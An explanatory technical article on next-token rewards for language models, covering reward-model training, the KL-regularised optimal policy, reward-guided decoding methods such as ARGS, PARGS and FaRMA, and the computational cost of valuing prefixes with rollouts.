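# Next-token rewards for language models: how they are computed and why it is costly

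## What is a next-token reward, and what is it needed for?

A next-token reward is a number that measures how much one token helps or harms a response that a language model is still writing. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Developers want these rewards because a model chooses one token at a time, but the judgements they use to improve it are nearly always about finished responses.

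To make that choice, the model takes the prompt and the tokens written so far and assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. This procedure is autoregressive generation, and the unfinished response at any moment is the prefix. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities,

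$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. The symbol $\pi$ denotes the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and collects rewards, and it means a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. Ordinary generation never goes back to revise a token, so an early mistake stays in the text and shapes everything after it.

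### Scoring a finished response

Judgements of quality usually come as preference pairs. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person, or now often another language model, marks the better one. Suppose the prompt asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with vinegar. One response begins with "No" and explains that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The other begins with "Yes" and recommends the mixture for kitchen tiles. The label records that the "No" response was judged better, but not which words made it better.

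A whole-response reward model turns such pairs into scores. In the standard design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes at textbook length, developers take a language model, add a small linear layer that outputs a single number, and read that number off at the last token of the response. They train it on the assumption, due to Bradley and Terry in 1952, that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

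$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model gives the "No" response 2.0 and the "Yes" response −0.5, the difference is 2.5. The implied probability that "No" is preferred is $\sigma(2.5)$, or about 0.92, and the loss is 0.08. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.58, and training would push them strongly towards the right order. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a reward of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The loss has no term for any position before the last.

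### Text as a sequence of decisions

Defining a reward for a single token requires treating writing as a sequence of actions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual formalism, a token-level decision process. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. The state has to include the whole text because a single word does not carry enough history to determine what should follow, which *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) illustrates with the word "brown" in a sentence about a brown fox. This environment is simpler than a robot's or a board game's because the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling of tokens.

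The reward model's score is given only at the final token, and every earlier token gets zero. (In practice each token also gets a small penalty for straying from the original model, but this penalty doesn't measure quality.) Many implementations instead treat the complete response as one action with one reward, which is how Lambert presents the standard setup. Rafailov and colleagues point out that practitioners learn the reward as though a response were a single action, but then optimise it with algorithms that estimate values token by token.

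Three standard definitions spread the final reward over the moves. Write $s$ for the current state and $s + a$ for the state after token $a$. The value of $s$ under a policy is the average final reward over all the ways in which that policy might finish the response,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y) \mid s\big].$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s, a)$ is the same average given that the next token is $a$. Because appending a token is deterministic and earns nothing before the end, it equals $V^{\pi}(s + a)$; for a finished response, the value is just its reward. The advantage is the difference between the two,

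$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = V^{\pi}(s + a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

the value after the token minus the value before it.

In the bleach example, suppose the policy opens with "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time, and that the average reward is 1.8 for responses opening with "No" and −0.7 for those opening with "Yes". The value before the first token is then 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × (−0.7) = 0.8, so the token "No" has an advantage of +1.0 and "Yes" has an advantage of −1.5. If a response opening with "No" receives a final reward of 2.0, the advantages of its remaining tokens add up to 0.2. The advantages along any response always sum to its final reward minus the value at the start, so they spread the reward model's single score across the tokens. Here most of the credit goes to the first word, which matches intuition.

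The mean is only one way to summarise the rewards of a prefix's possible continuations. If half of the continuations earn 0 and half earn 4, the mean is 2 and the maximum is 4. A policy that has learnt to seek reward will choose the continuations that earn 4 more often, so the mean understates the reward it can get from the prefix. A soft maximum, which lies between the mean and the maximum, suits such a policy and follows from the training objective.

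### The best policy near the base model

Developers do not ask for the highest possible reward. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the base model, the model as it was before training or steering began:

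$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over responses drawn from the new policy. The weight $\beta$ controls how large the penalty is for departing from the base model.

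This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

Lambert works through the derivation. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and flipping its sign turns it into the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution $\pi^*$ above, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. If the two bleach responses were the only ones possible, with base probabilities of 60% and 40% and rewards of 2.0 and −0.5, the best policy would give the "No" response a probability of 95% at $\beta = 1$ and 71% at $\beta = 5$.

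With two responses, the normaliser $Z(x)$ is a sum of two terms. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can generate about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model must score a complete response for each term, so no computer can carry out the sum. Sampling responses from the base model gives an estimate, but when $\beta$ is small, a few rare, high-scoring responses make up most of the total, and a sample of ordinary size will usually miss them.

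The same obstacle reappears at the level of single tokens. The optimal policy's next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V^*(s + a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big[e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \mid s\big],$$

which is what the identity that Rafailov and colleagues derive amounts to when the only reward comes at the end. $V^*$ is the soft maximum. It approaches the plain mean when $\beta$ is large and the true maximum when $\beta$ is small. For the prefix with rewards of 0 and 4 it is about 3.3 at $\beta = 1$. A rival prefix from which every continuation earns 2.5 looks better by the mean and worse by the soft maximum, so the choice of summary can reverse which token deserves the higher reward.

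The exponent in this formula is an advantage, and an exact method would use it as the next-token reward. Before any token is written, the soft value $V^*$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the uncomputable normaliser, a sum over all possible responses. The soft value of every later prefix has the same form, with the sum taken over the continuations that remain.

### Training a policy and guiding a frozen one

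Reinforcement learning avoids computing the normaliser by sampling responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each generated token in proportion to a number assigned to that token. In the simplest algorithms, every token in a response gets the same number, computed from the final reward. An accurate advantage for each token would distinguish the token that decided the outcome from the filler around it. Training changes the policy's weights, and afterwards the policy runs without a reward model.

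Guided decoding leaves the weights alone. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, give the motive: fine-tuning a large model costs more than most users can afford, whereas a reward model can be smaller and can serve with different base models. At each step the software adds a reward to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token,

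$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(s + a),$$

and then either takes the highest-scoring candidate or converts the scores back into probabilities and draws from them. (Rashid and colleagues write the weight the other way up, so that their beta multiplies the reward.) The conversion needs a normaliser too, but that one sums over the vocabulary for a single position, at most some tens of thousands of terms, and a computer handles it easily. If $r(s + a)$ were the soft value $V^*(s + a)$, the procedure would sample exactly from the optimal policy. The term $V^*(s)$ drops out because all candidates share it. Everything depends, then, on where $r(s + a)$ comes from, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, identify this as the main difficulty of the approach, since whole-response reward models do not supply it.

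### Written tokens, candidate tokens and the value of a prefix

The phrase "token-level reward" covers quantities that take very different amounts of computation. Reinforcement learning uses a score for each token in a completed response, so a 200-token response needs 200 scores. Guided decoding uses scores for candidates for the next token, before one is chosen. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that could mean ten million scores over the same 200 positions. The true value of a prefix is a third quantity, which depends on all the endings that a given policy might write from there.

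Scoring the tokens already written in a response takes little extra computation because nearly all language models, and the reward models made from them, are causal transformers. A mask prevents each position from using any later one. The output at position 40 depends only on the prompt and the first 40 tokens, so it is the same whether the response stops there or continues for another 160. One pass over a finished response therefore yields an output at every position, each computed as though the response had ended there. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, notes that standard training uses only the last of these outputs and discards the rest. Subtracting each output from the next gives one number per written token without running the model again. These numbers are advantages only if the outputs are values, which the architecture does not guarantee.

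An ordinary reward model must process each candidate token as a separate input because its final layer has only one output. A language model's final layer has one output for each token in the vocabulary, so a single pass scores every possible next token. To score a candidate with an ordinary reward model, the software must append it to the text and run the model. Caching reduces the computation by storing intermediate results for the tokens already processed, so the model computes only the new token's results and combines them with the stored ones. The cache uses more memory as the text grows, and each candidate is still a separate input. The decoding procedure of Rashid and colleagues scores only the base model's $k$ most probable tokens at each step, but ten candidates at each of 200 positions still make 2,000 scored inputs for one response. Autoregressive reward models, which Xu and colleagues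 introduced, avoid running a separate input for each candidate by keeping a language model's output layer.

Nikulkov stresses that the true value of a prefix, its expected final reward, depends on the policy that writes the continuation and differs from the intrinsic quality of the existing text. No choice of output layer can therefore produce it. A half-written proof with an error in its third line has a high value under a policy that tends to correct such errors and a low one under a policy that builds on them. Finding the value requires either sampling completions (rollouts) and scoring how they end, or training another network, a critic, to predict the result. A critic's targets come from the policy's own responses, so each update to the policy leaves the critic's predictions slightly out of date.

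## Why can a reward model trained on whole responses not score an unfinished one?

Guided decoding needs a score for every prefix that a candidate token would produce. Developers usually already have a whole-response reward model, which will output a score for any text, finished or not, but ordinary training does not determine what it outputs on unfinished text. Training a model on prefixes also requires a target, which defines what an unfinished response is worth. The published methods use different targets, which can rank the same two prefixes in opposite orders.

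### Scoring prefixes anyway: ARGS

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed the most direct method, a form of guided decoding in which an ordinary whole-response reward model scores each candidate token. They chose ten candidates at each step and a reward weight of 1.5. The weight corresponds to $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ was about 0.67. Their base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. On finished responses from that dataset, their reward model picked the preferred one 74.58% of the time.

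Compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's most probable token, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56%. GPT-4 rated its responses as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The same reward model both guided the text and graded it, so part of the increase could come from the last token alone, because the scores used to choose that token are nearly the same as the final evaluation scores. The GPT-4 comparison avoids this problem, but its 64.33% includes ties. Raising the weight increased the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a large weight favours short-term reward over the coherence of the whole text.

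### What the training leaves undetermined

Rashid and colleagues show in Theorem 1 of their 2024 paper that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses can give a prefix any score. They prove this by counting equations and unknowns. The score of a prefix is the sum of its tokens' rewards, so a 200-token response has 200 unknown rewards, but the loss depends only on their total. A three-token response with a total reward of 2 could have token rewards of 0, 0 and 2, or 2, 0 and 0, or 5, −4 and 1. The loss is the same in each case, but the score after the first token is 0, 2 or 5. Responses that begin with the same tokens share those tokens' rewards, but this still doesn't determine the prefix scores, because the possible responses form a tree and the loss constrains only its leaves, which are the finished responses.

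A reward model can give zero to every token except the last, which receives the whole reward, and still minimise the loss perfectly. In guided decoding, this model scores every candidate zero until the final token, so the base model's probabilities don't change before then. In the bleach example, the base model would still open with "Yes" 40% of the time, and the reward would have no effect until the recommendation for kitchen tiles was complete.

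The theorem describes what the loss allows, but a trained network may do better than the loss requires. The same weights produce the output at every position, so the scores for different prefixes aren't independent. Developers also start from a language model whose internal state at token 40 already holds a good deal of information about the first 40 tokens. Some of what the network learns about endings may therefore carry over to prefixes, though how much has to be measured.

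### What ordinary reward models output on prefixes

Nikulkov made the most direct measurement, using seven reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each preference pair, the test checked whether the model's output at the middle token was higher for the preferred response than for the other one. The models ranked 48% to 60% of pairs correctly at the middle token, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 84% to 94% at the last token.

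Nikulkov's second set of models shows that, at least for this dataset, the first half of a response contains enough information to score it. These models had the same architecture and data as the first set, but their training loss had extra terms, one of which pulled the output at each position towards the model's own final score. Accuracy at the middle token rose to 88.9% for the largest model, while accuracy at the last token stayed at about 93.6%. Ordinary training had therefore left information from the first half out of the score at the middle token. Results vary with the data, however. On HH-RLHF, the extra terms raised accuracy at the middle token from 53.3% to only 66.1%, compared with 72.5% at the last token.

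The ordinary models' scores also changed erratically from one token to the next. For the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the mean squared change between neighbouring tokens was 9.18. A typical change was therefore about 3 points, larger than the 2.5-point gap between the good and bad answers about bleach. The extra loss terms reduced the mean squared change to 0.06.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a weak signal much earlier in the text. On pairs from HH-RLHF, existing reward models' rankings matched the final label 57% of the time when they scored only the first five tokens, and 60% of the time when they scored the first 50. These figures look better when compared with the 74.58% that Khanov and colleagues' model reached on finished responses from the same dataset. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge which of two prefixes was better as it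 stood, and the reward models agreed with those judgements more than 65% of the time at every length. So the models respond to the quality of the visible text, but that quality is a poor guide to how the response will turn out. At five tokens, the judges' preferences matched the final label in fewer than 45% of pairs.

The scores of longer prefixes correlate more strongly with the scores of full responses. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and the score of the full response, using the reward model ArmoRM and five sampled responses for each prompt. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which raises the correlation. Differences between prompts can also raise it, because a prompt that leads to high scores does so for both prefixes and full responses, but these differences don't help in choosing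 a token. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) also reports a positive correlation between the rewards of partial and complete responses, for text generated in blocks of fixed size.

The difference from Nikulkov's result may be partly due to how the text was given to the reward model. Nikulkov read the model's output in the middle of a longer input, whereas the *InCo-DPO* experiment scored the first 100 tokens as a separate input. If the software adds the usual end marker to such an input, the reward model receives the kind of text it was trained on and rates it as a finished response that ends abruptly. That rating is still not the value of the prefix, because a careful proof that stops halfway is a bad answer even if the completed proof might have received a top score.

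Even so, developers can use these scores to choose between long stretches of text. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) describes Speculative Rejection, a 2024 method that generates many responses at once and drops those that a whole-response reward model scores low midway. Quamar and colleagues sample several candidates for each block of text, keep the one with the highest score and spend most of their samples on the early blocks. With Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred their responses to unguided ones 78.00% of the time. Sampling 30 complete responses and keeping the best, with the same computing budget, won 68.67% of the time. Choosing single tokens with these scores is harder because the candidates differ by only one token and most tokens hardly matter, so jumps of 3 points can hide the small difference between them.

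### What the errors cost a guided model

Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with their own method, PARGS, which also trains the reward model on prefixes, to see whether prefix scores were the weak point of ARGS. The table gives average rewards over 100 responses, with standard errors of about 0.1 to 0.3. The unguided responses come from ordinary sampling.

| Task and base model | Unguided | ARGS | PARGS | p-value, PARGS against ARGS |
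|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 0.000005 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.46 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

ARGS beats unguided sampling on average in every row, so its prefix scores carry some information. Training on prefixes helps a lot with summaries, a little on UltraFeedback and not measurably in dialogue. PARGS also differs from ARGS in that it samples its tokens instead of taking the top-scoring one. When Rashid and colleagues made PARGS greedy too, its dialogue score fell to −0.97, the same as that of ARGS. On English-to-German translation, ARGS had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) of 29.4, compared with 31.7 for no guidance and 33.2 for greedy PARGS. The standard errors for translation are about 3.5, so these differences could be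 due to chance.

A year later, several of the same researchers repeated the comparison with newer models. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) report average rewards for summaries of 0.98 without guidance, 1.46 with ARGS and 1.56 with PARGS. The advantage of PARGS over ARGS on this task, which had been large, was now less than one standard error.

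The 2024 paper also includes a small test in which two people chose the more promising summary from each pair, with some summaries cut off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full summaries, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the cut ones. There were about ten pairs at each length, too few to measure the effect with any precision, though the drop follows the same pattern as Nikulkov's.

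Xu and colleagues ran ARGS as a baseline for GenARM on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts that calls for longer responses than the 128 tokens of the original ARGS experiments. A weight of 1.5 produced gibberish, so they looked for the largest weight that didn't and settled on 0.4, which is equivalent to raising beta from 0.67 to 2.5. They conjecture that the prefix scores are inaccurate, especially in longer responses.

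The jumps that Nikulkov measured make this plausible. Suppose noise alone makes two candidates' scores differ by 3 points. A weight of 1.5 then multiplies the odds between them by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, while a weight of 0.4 multiplies them by about 3.3. A language model will soon write nonsense if the odds between candidates shift by a random factor of 90 at every token. But the best weight might have changed even if the prefix scores had been accurate, because Xu and colleagues had trained their own reward model on different data, and reward models differ in how widely their scores spread.

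### Three definitions of a prefix's worth

Even if a developer could make a network output any desired number for each prefix, they would still have to choose that number. Controlled Decoding, a 2024 method by Mudgal and colleagues, uses the mean reward of the completions that the base model would write, which is the ordinary value of the prefix under that model. They sample completions from the base model, score them with a whole-response reward model and train a second network to predict those scores, using squared error as the loss. Nikulkov also aims at a mean, but takes it over the continuations in the training data. Nikulkov's extra loss terms reach this mean only approximately. In Nikulkov's tests, the errors still correlated with the predictions, which would not happen if the predictions were true means.

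The soft value $V^*$ is the target that matches the standard objective exactly. It equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the mean of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's completions, so computing it in full would require a sum over exponentially many completions.

The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues introduces FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), which aims at the best reward reachable from the prefix,

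$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_{y \text{ extending } s} r(x, y).$$

Searching through all completions is impossible, so they train a condition that links each prefix to the next token only:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} V(s + a).$$

If this condition holds at every position, applying it repeatedly leads from the prefix to the end of the best response, where the value is the response's actual reward. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses and a squared penalty for violating the condition on prefixes of preferred responses. Taking the maximum over the whole vocabulary is practical because FaRMA's network scores every next token in one pass.

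An example from the same paper shows how much the targets can differ. After prefix A, the base model writes an ending with reward +6 half the time and one with reward −6 the other half. After prefix B, it always writes an ending with reward +4.

| Target | Prefix A | Prefix B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 4 | B |
| Soft value, beta 10 | 1.70 | 4 | B |
| Soft value, beta 1 | 5.31 | 4 | A |
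| Maximum | 6 | 6 or less, here 4 | A |

Rashid and colleagues use the example to prove that a method that targets the mean can rank a prefix of the best possible response below some other prefix (Theorem 2). A method that targets the maximum cannot, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network (Theorem 3). This is because every prefix of the best response has a value equal to that response's reward, and no prefix can have a higher value, since no response has a higher reward.

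The soft value fails the same test when beta is above about 3, where the ranking of A and B reverses. But the soft value is the exact solution of the standard objective, so the test must measure something other than success at that objective.

### Letting prefixes inherit the label

Preference data offers a way round the choice of a target, and PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling) takes it. For each preference pair, Rashid and colleagues cut both responses to the same number of tokens, label the prefix of the preferred response as preferred, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the prefixes:

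$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w_{\le i}) - r(x, y^l_{\le i})\big),$$

where $y_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ tokens. This needs no completions and no base model. Using every prefix would multiply the training data by the length of the responses, so they draw a random subset. With one and a half times as many prefix pairs as there were original pairs, the average reward on summaries was 2.32, and going to three times as many brought no further gain.

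They concede that people would find it hard to compare two unfinished texts. Their Lemma 2 identifies what the inherited labels teach instead. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the scores of two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(s_1) - r(s_2)\big) = P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid s_1, s_2),$$

where the probability is taken over the responses in the preference data that begin with those prefixes. The score thus measures a prefix's chance of ending up in the winning response, which is yet another definition of its worth. It ignores the margin of victory. In the example, suppose that the data contains A's two endings equally often and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The +6 ending beats B's ending 88% of the time and the −6 ending practically never does, so A wins 44% of comparisons and scores only 0.24 below B. The mean puts it 4 points below.

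Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues gives a counterexample to their own earlier method. It involves four responses to one prompt. The best response and two bad ones open with the same token, and a middling response opens with a different one. The dataset holds three comparisons: the best response beats the middling one, and the middling one beats each of the bad ones. When the responses are cut to their first token, the best response's opening wins once and loses twice. The lemma then gives that opening a preference probability of 1/3, so its score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, below that of the middling response's opening. Guidance would steer the base model away from the best response at the first token because the dataset contains more bad continuations of its opening than good ones.

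Xie and colleagues set a stricter requirement, which they call score consistency. If one finished response outscores another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other response's prefix of the same length. They prove that token-by-token search using a reward model with this property would find the response the model rates highest. But the requirement forces prefixes A and B to tie. A must score at least as high as B because A's good ending beats B's ending, and B must score at least as high as A because B's ending beats A's bad one. The search then can't use their scores to choose between them.

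In practice Xie and colleagues relax the requirement. They drop every prefix pair that an existing whole-response reward model ranks opposite to the inherited label, and give more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely. When they used the resulting model in ARGS, the share of responses that won or tied against the base model rose from 56.33% to 57.00% with Llama 3.2 3B and from 52.67% to 55.33% with Llama 3 8B.

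PARGS also differs from the standard objective. The exact policy takes all its next-token probabilities from one distribution over full responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS instead computes each one as a ratio of probabilities from two different optimal policies, one for texts of $i$ tokens and one for texts of $i - 1$. They accept this difference because the method avoids both arbitrary scores and sums over exponentially many continuations.

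### Should the value depend on the base model?

In the FaRMA paper, Rashid and colleagues argue that the score for an unfinished response should not depend on how the base model would usually finish it. They think it makes no sense to improve the base model using a value that reflects its present habits. If the model tends to spoil a promising opening, the remedy is to steer the rest of the text, because a low score for the opening would lose the chance of a good response.

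To test the argument, suppose the base model in their example reaches A's good ending 1% of the time instead of 50%. The maximum is still 6, but the soft value at a beta of 1 falls from 5.31 to 1.40, well below B's 4. Suppose also that the base model is equally likely to begin with A or B, and that guidance continues after the choice. Guidance by the maximum picks A 88% of the time and then almost always steers to the good ending, because that ending's 12-point advantage in reward outweighs the base model's 99 to 1 odds against it. The optimal policy picks A only 7% of the time.

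| Guidance at beta 1 | Average reward | Divergence from the base model | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5.76 | 4.38 | 1.38 |
| Soft value | 4.14 | 0.76 | 3.38 |

Rashid and colleagues are right if a developer wants only the highest reward. A later token can rescue a poor opening, and it doesn't matter how rarely the base model would produce that token unaided. Their claim is wrong under the standard objective, which subtracts a penalty for every departure from the base model. Reaching an ending with a probability of 1% incurs a large penalty, and the value of the prefix has to include it. The penalty is there because reward models are least reliable on completions that the base model almost never writes. A maximum over all completions treats these like any others.

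Using the mean is the opposite mistake, because it scores the prefix as though guidance would stop after the current token and the base model would write the rest alone. This is reasonable when beta is large, since guidance is then weak and the soft value approaches the mean. At a beta of 1 in the original example, guidance by the mean would choose A 2% of the time, while the optimal policy chooses it 79% of the time.

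The maximum is also hard to estimate. A maximum over many noisy predictions tends to pick ones that are too high. For example, if the scores of 50,000 next tokens had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error would be a little over 4. The maximum can also be uninformative early in a response. If the bleach answer starts with "Yes", the best continuation might immediately correct this and then give a good explanation, so its reward could be nearly as high as that of the answer that starts with "No".

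Experiments have not yet shown which target works best. Rashid and colleagues report an average reward of 2.05 for FaRMA and 1.15 for Controlled Decoding on summaries, and 1.80 and 1.24 respectively in dialogue. However, the two methods also differ in architecture, loss and training data, and nobody in these comparisons trained the same network on each of the mean, the soft value and the maximum.

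Independence from the base model does have a practical advantage, which Rashid and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024. A network trained on the base model's completions, as in Controlled Decoding, needs new completions and new training whenever the developer changes the base model. PARGS and FaRMA learn from preference data alone, so one reward model can in principle guide several base models. The mean and the soft value must be estimated again for each base model, because both are averages over what that particular model would write next.

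## What does it cost to measure a token's worth by completing the response?

The direct way to value a prefix is to stop there, let a model finish the response several times, score each finished response and average the scores. With $N$ rollouts $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(N)}$ from a prefix $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(x, y^{(i)}\big).$$

Repeating this after the next token and subtracting the first average from the second estimates that token's advantage. Statisticians call such an average over random samples a Monte Carlo estimate. The reward model scores only finished responses, as it learnt to do, and the estimate is right on average even when $N$ is 1. The method is also easy to apply to text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that software can return to any point in a response by feeding the prefix back to the model,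 which few reinforcement-learning environments allow.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a response has 500 tokens and every rollout also ends at token 500. A rollout from the first token generates 499 more tokens, one from the second generates 498, and so on, so one rollout from each position takes 124,750 tokens in total. With eight rollouts from each position, labeling the 500 tokens requires generating 998,000. In general, $N$ rollouts from each position of a $T$-token response generate $N\,T(T-1)/2$ tokens, so doubling the response length roughly quadruples the number of tokens generated.

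Labelling larger units takes far fewer tokens. If the response consists of ten steps of 50 tokens each, only the nine points between steps need rollouts, and eight rollouts from each point take 18,000 tokens in total. Guided decoding with ten candidates at each position takes ten times the 998,000 tokens. The times in the table assume 5,000 tokens a second, the top speed that Kazemnejad and colleagues give for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU.

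| Eight rollouts for each | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 50 tokens | 72 | 18,000 | 4 seconds |
| Written token | 3,992 | 998,000 | 3 minutes |
| Candidate token, ten per position | 39,920 | 9,980,000 | 33 minutes |

Each rollout also needs a score, so labelling every written token requires running the reward model on nearly 4,000 full responses. Most experiments with rollouts use mathematical problems, where a program can instead compare the final answer with a known one, using almost no compute.

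The waiting time depends on whether the response already exists. If it does, the software knows all its prefixes and can run the rollouts in parallel. In guided decoding, the software must finish the rollouts for each token before moving on to the next. Even with unlimited hardware, a 500-token response would require generating 124,750 tokens one after another, about 250 times as many as usual.

### Counting the rollouts

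If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value $p$ of a prefix is the chance of success, and estimating it from $N$ rollouts gives a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. With eight rollouts and a success rate near one half, the standard error is 0.18. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.25. Reducing that to 0.01 takes 5,000 rollouts from just before the token and 5,000 from just after it. Doing this for all 500 tokens of a single response would mean generating about 620 million tokens, which would take 35 hours on the same GPU.

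This precision is needed because the advantages are small. When the response comes from the policy itself, the advantages of successive tokens are uncorrelated, and their mean squares add up to the variance of the final reward, which is at most 0.25 here. The root-mean-square advantage over 500 tokens is therefore at most 0.022 per token. If the response is divided into ten steps instead, the limit is 0.16 per step. Reducing the standard error to these values takes 1,000 rollouts on each side of a token, but only 20 on each side of a step. Labelling steps takes less computation because there are fewer points to measure and the changes between them are larger, but it doesn't distinguish between the tokens within a step.

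Advantages are also uneven across steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a sample of solutions to competition problems hardly changed the chance of success. A few rollouts are enough to detect the occasional decisive step, like the opening "No" in the bleach example, but not to rank the many steps around it.

These figures are for the mean. The soft value is harder to estimate because rare endings can dominate it. In the earlier example, where the good ending had a probability of 1%, the soft value at a beta of 1 was 1.40. Eight rollouts from the base model miss that ending 92% of the time, which makes the estimate −6, the reward of the bad ending.

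### Labelling steps to train a reward model

A developer can run rollouts once to label a set of responses, then train a reward model on the labels. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for the steps of mathematical solutions. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. From the end of each step, a language model called the completer writes eight continuations, and a program checks their final answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

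Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 270,000 to MATH, a set of competition problems. If a typical solution has six steps, the labelling takes about 18 million rollouts. Reinforcement learning with the resulting step rewards raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. A reward model that judged only whole solutions raised it to 31.3%.

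To check the labels, they annotated 160 steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, because a hard label marks a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the step is labeled correct 34% of the time with four rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. Using fewer rollouts makes it more likely that a correct step is labeled wrong. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, all four rollouts fail 66% of the time.

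Soft labels came closer to the human annotations as the number of rollouts grew, but Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between reward models trained on soft and on hard labels. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) later did find a difference, which they reported in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Their reward model classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels.

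### Searching for the first error

Luo and colleagues' method, OmegaPRM, avoids running rollouts at every step by searching only for the first error in a wrong solution. In their view, a step-level reward model needs no labels beyond that point. The method runs eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the error must lie in the second half, and if none does, it probably lies in the first. The method then repeats this on the half judged to contain the error. A solution cut into 16 pieces needs four rounds, or 32 rollouts, compared with 120 for labelling every cut.

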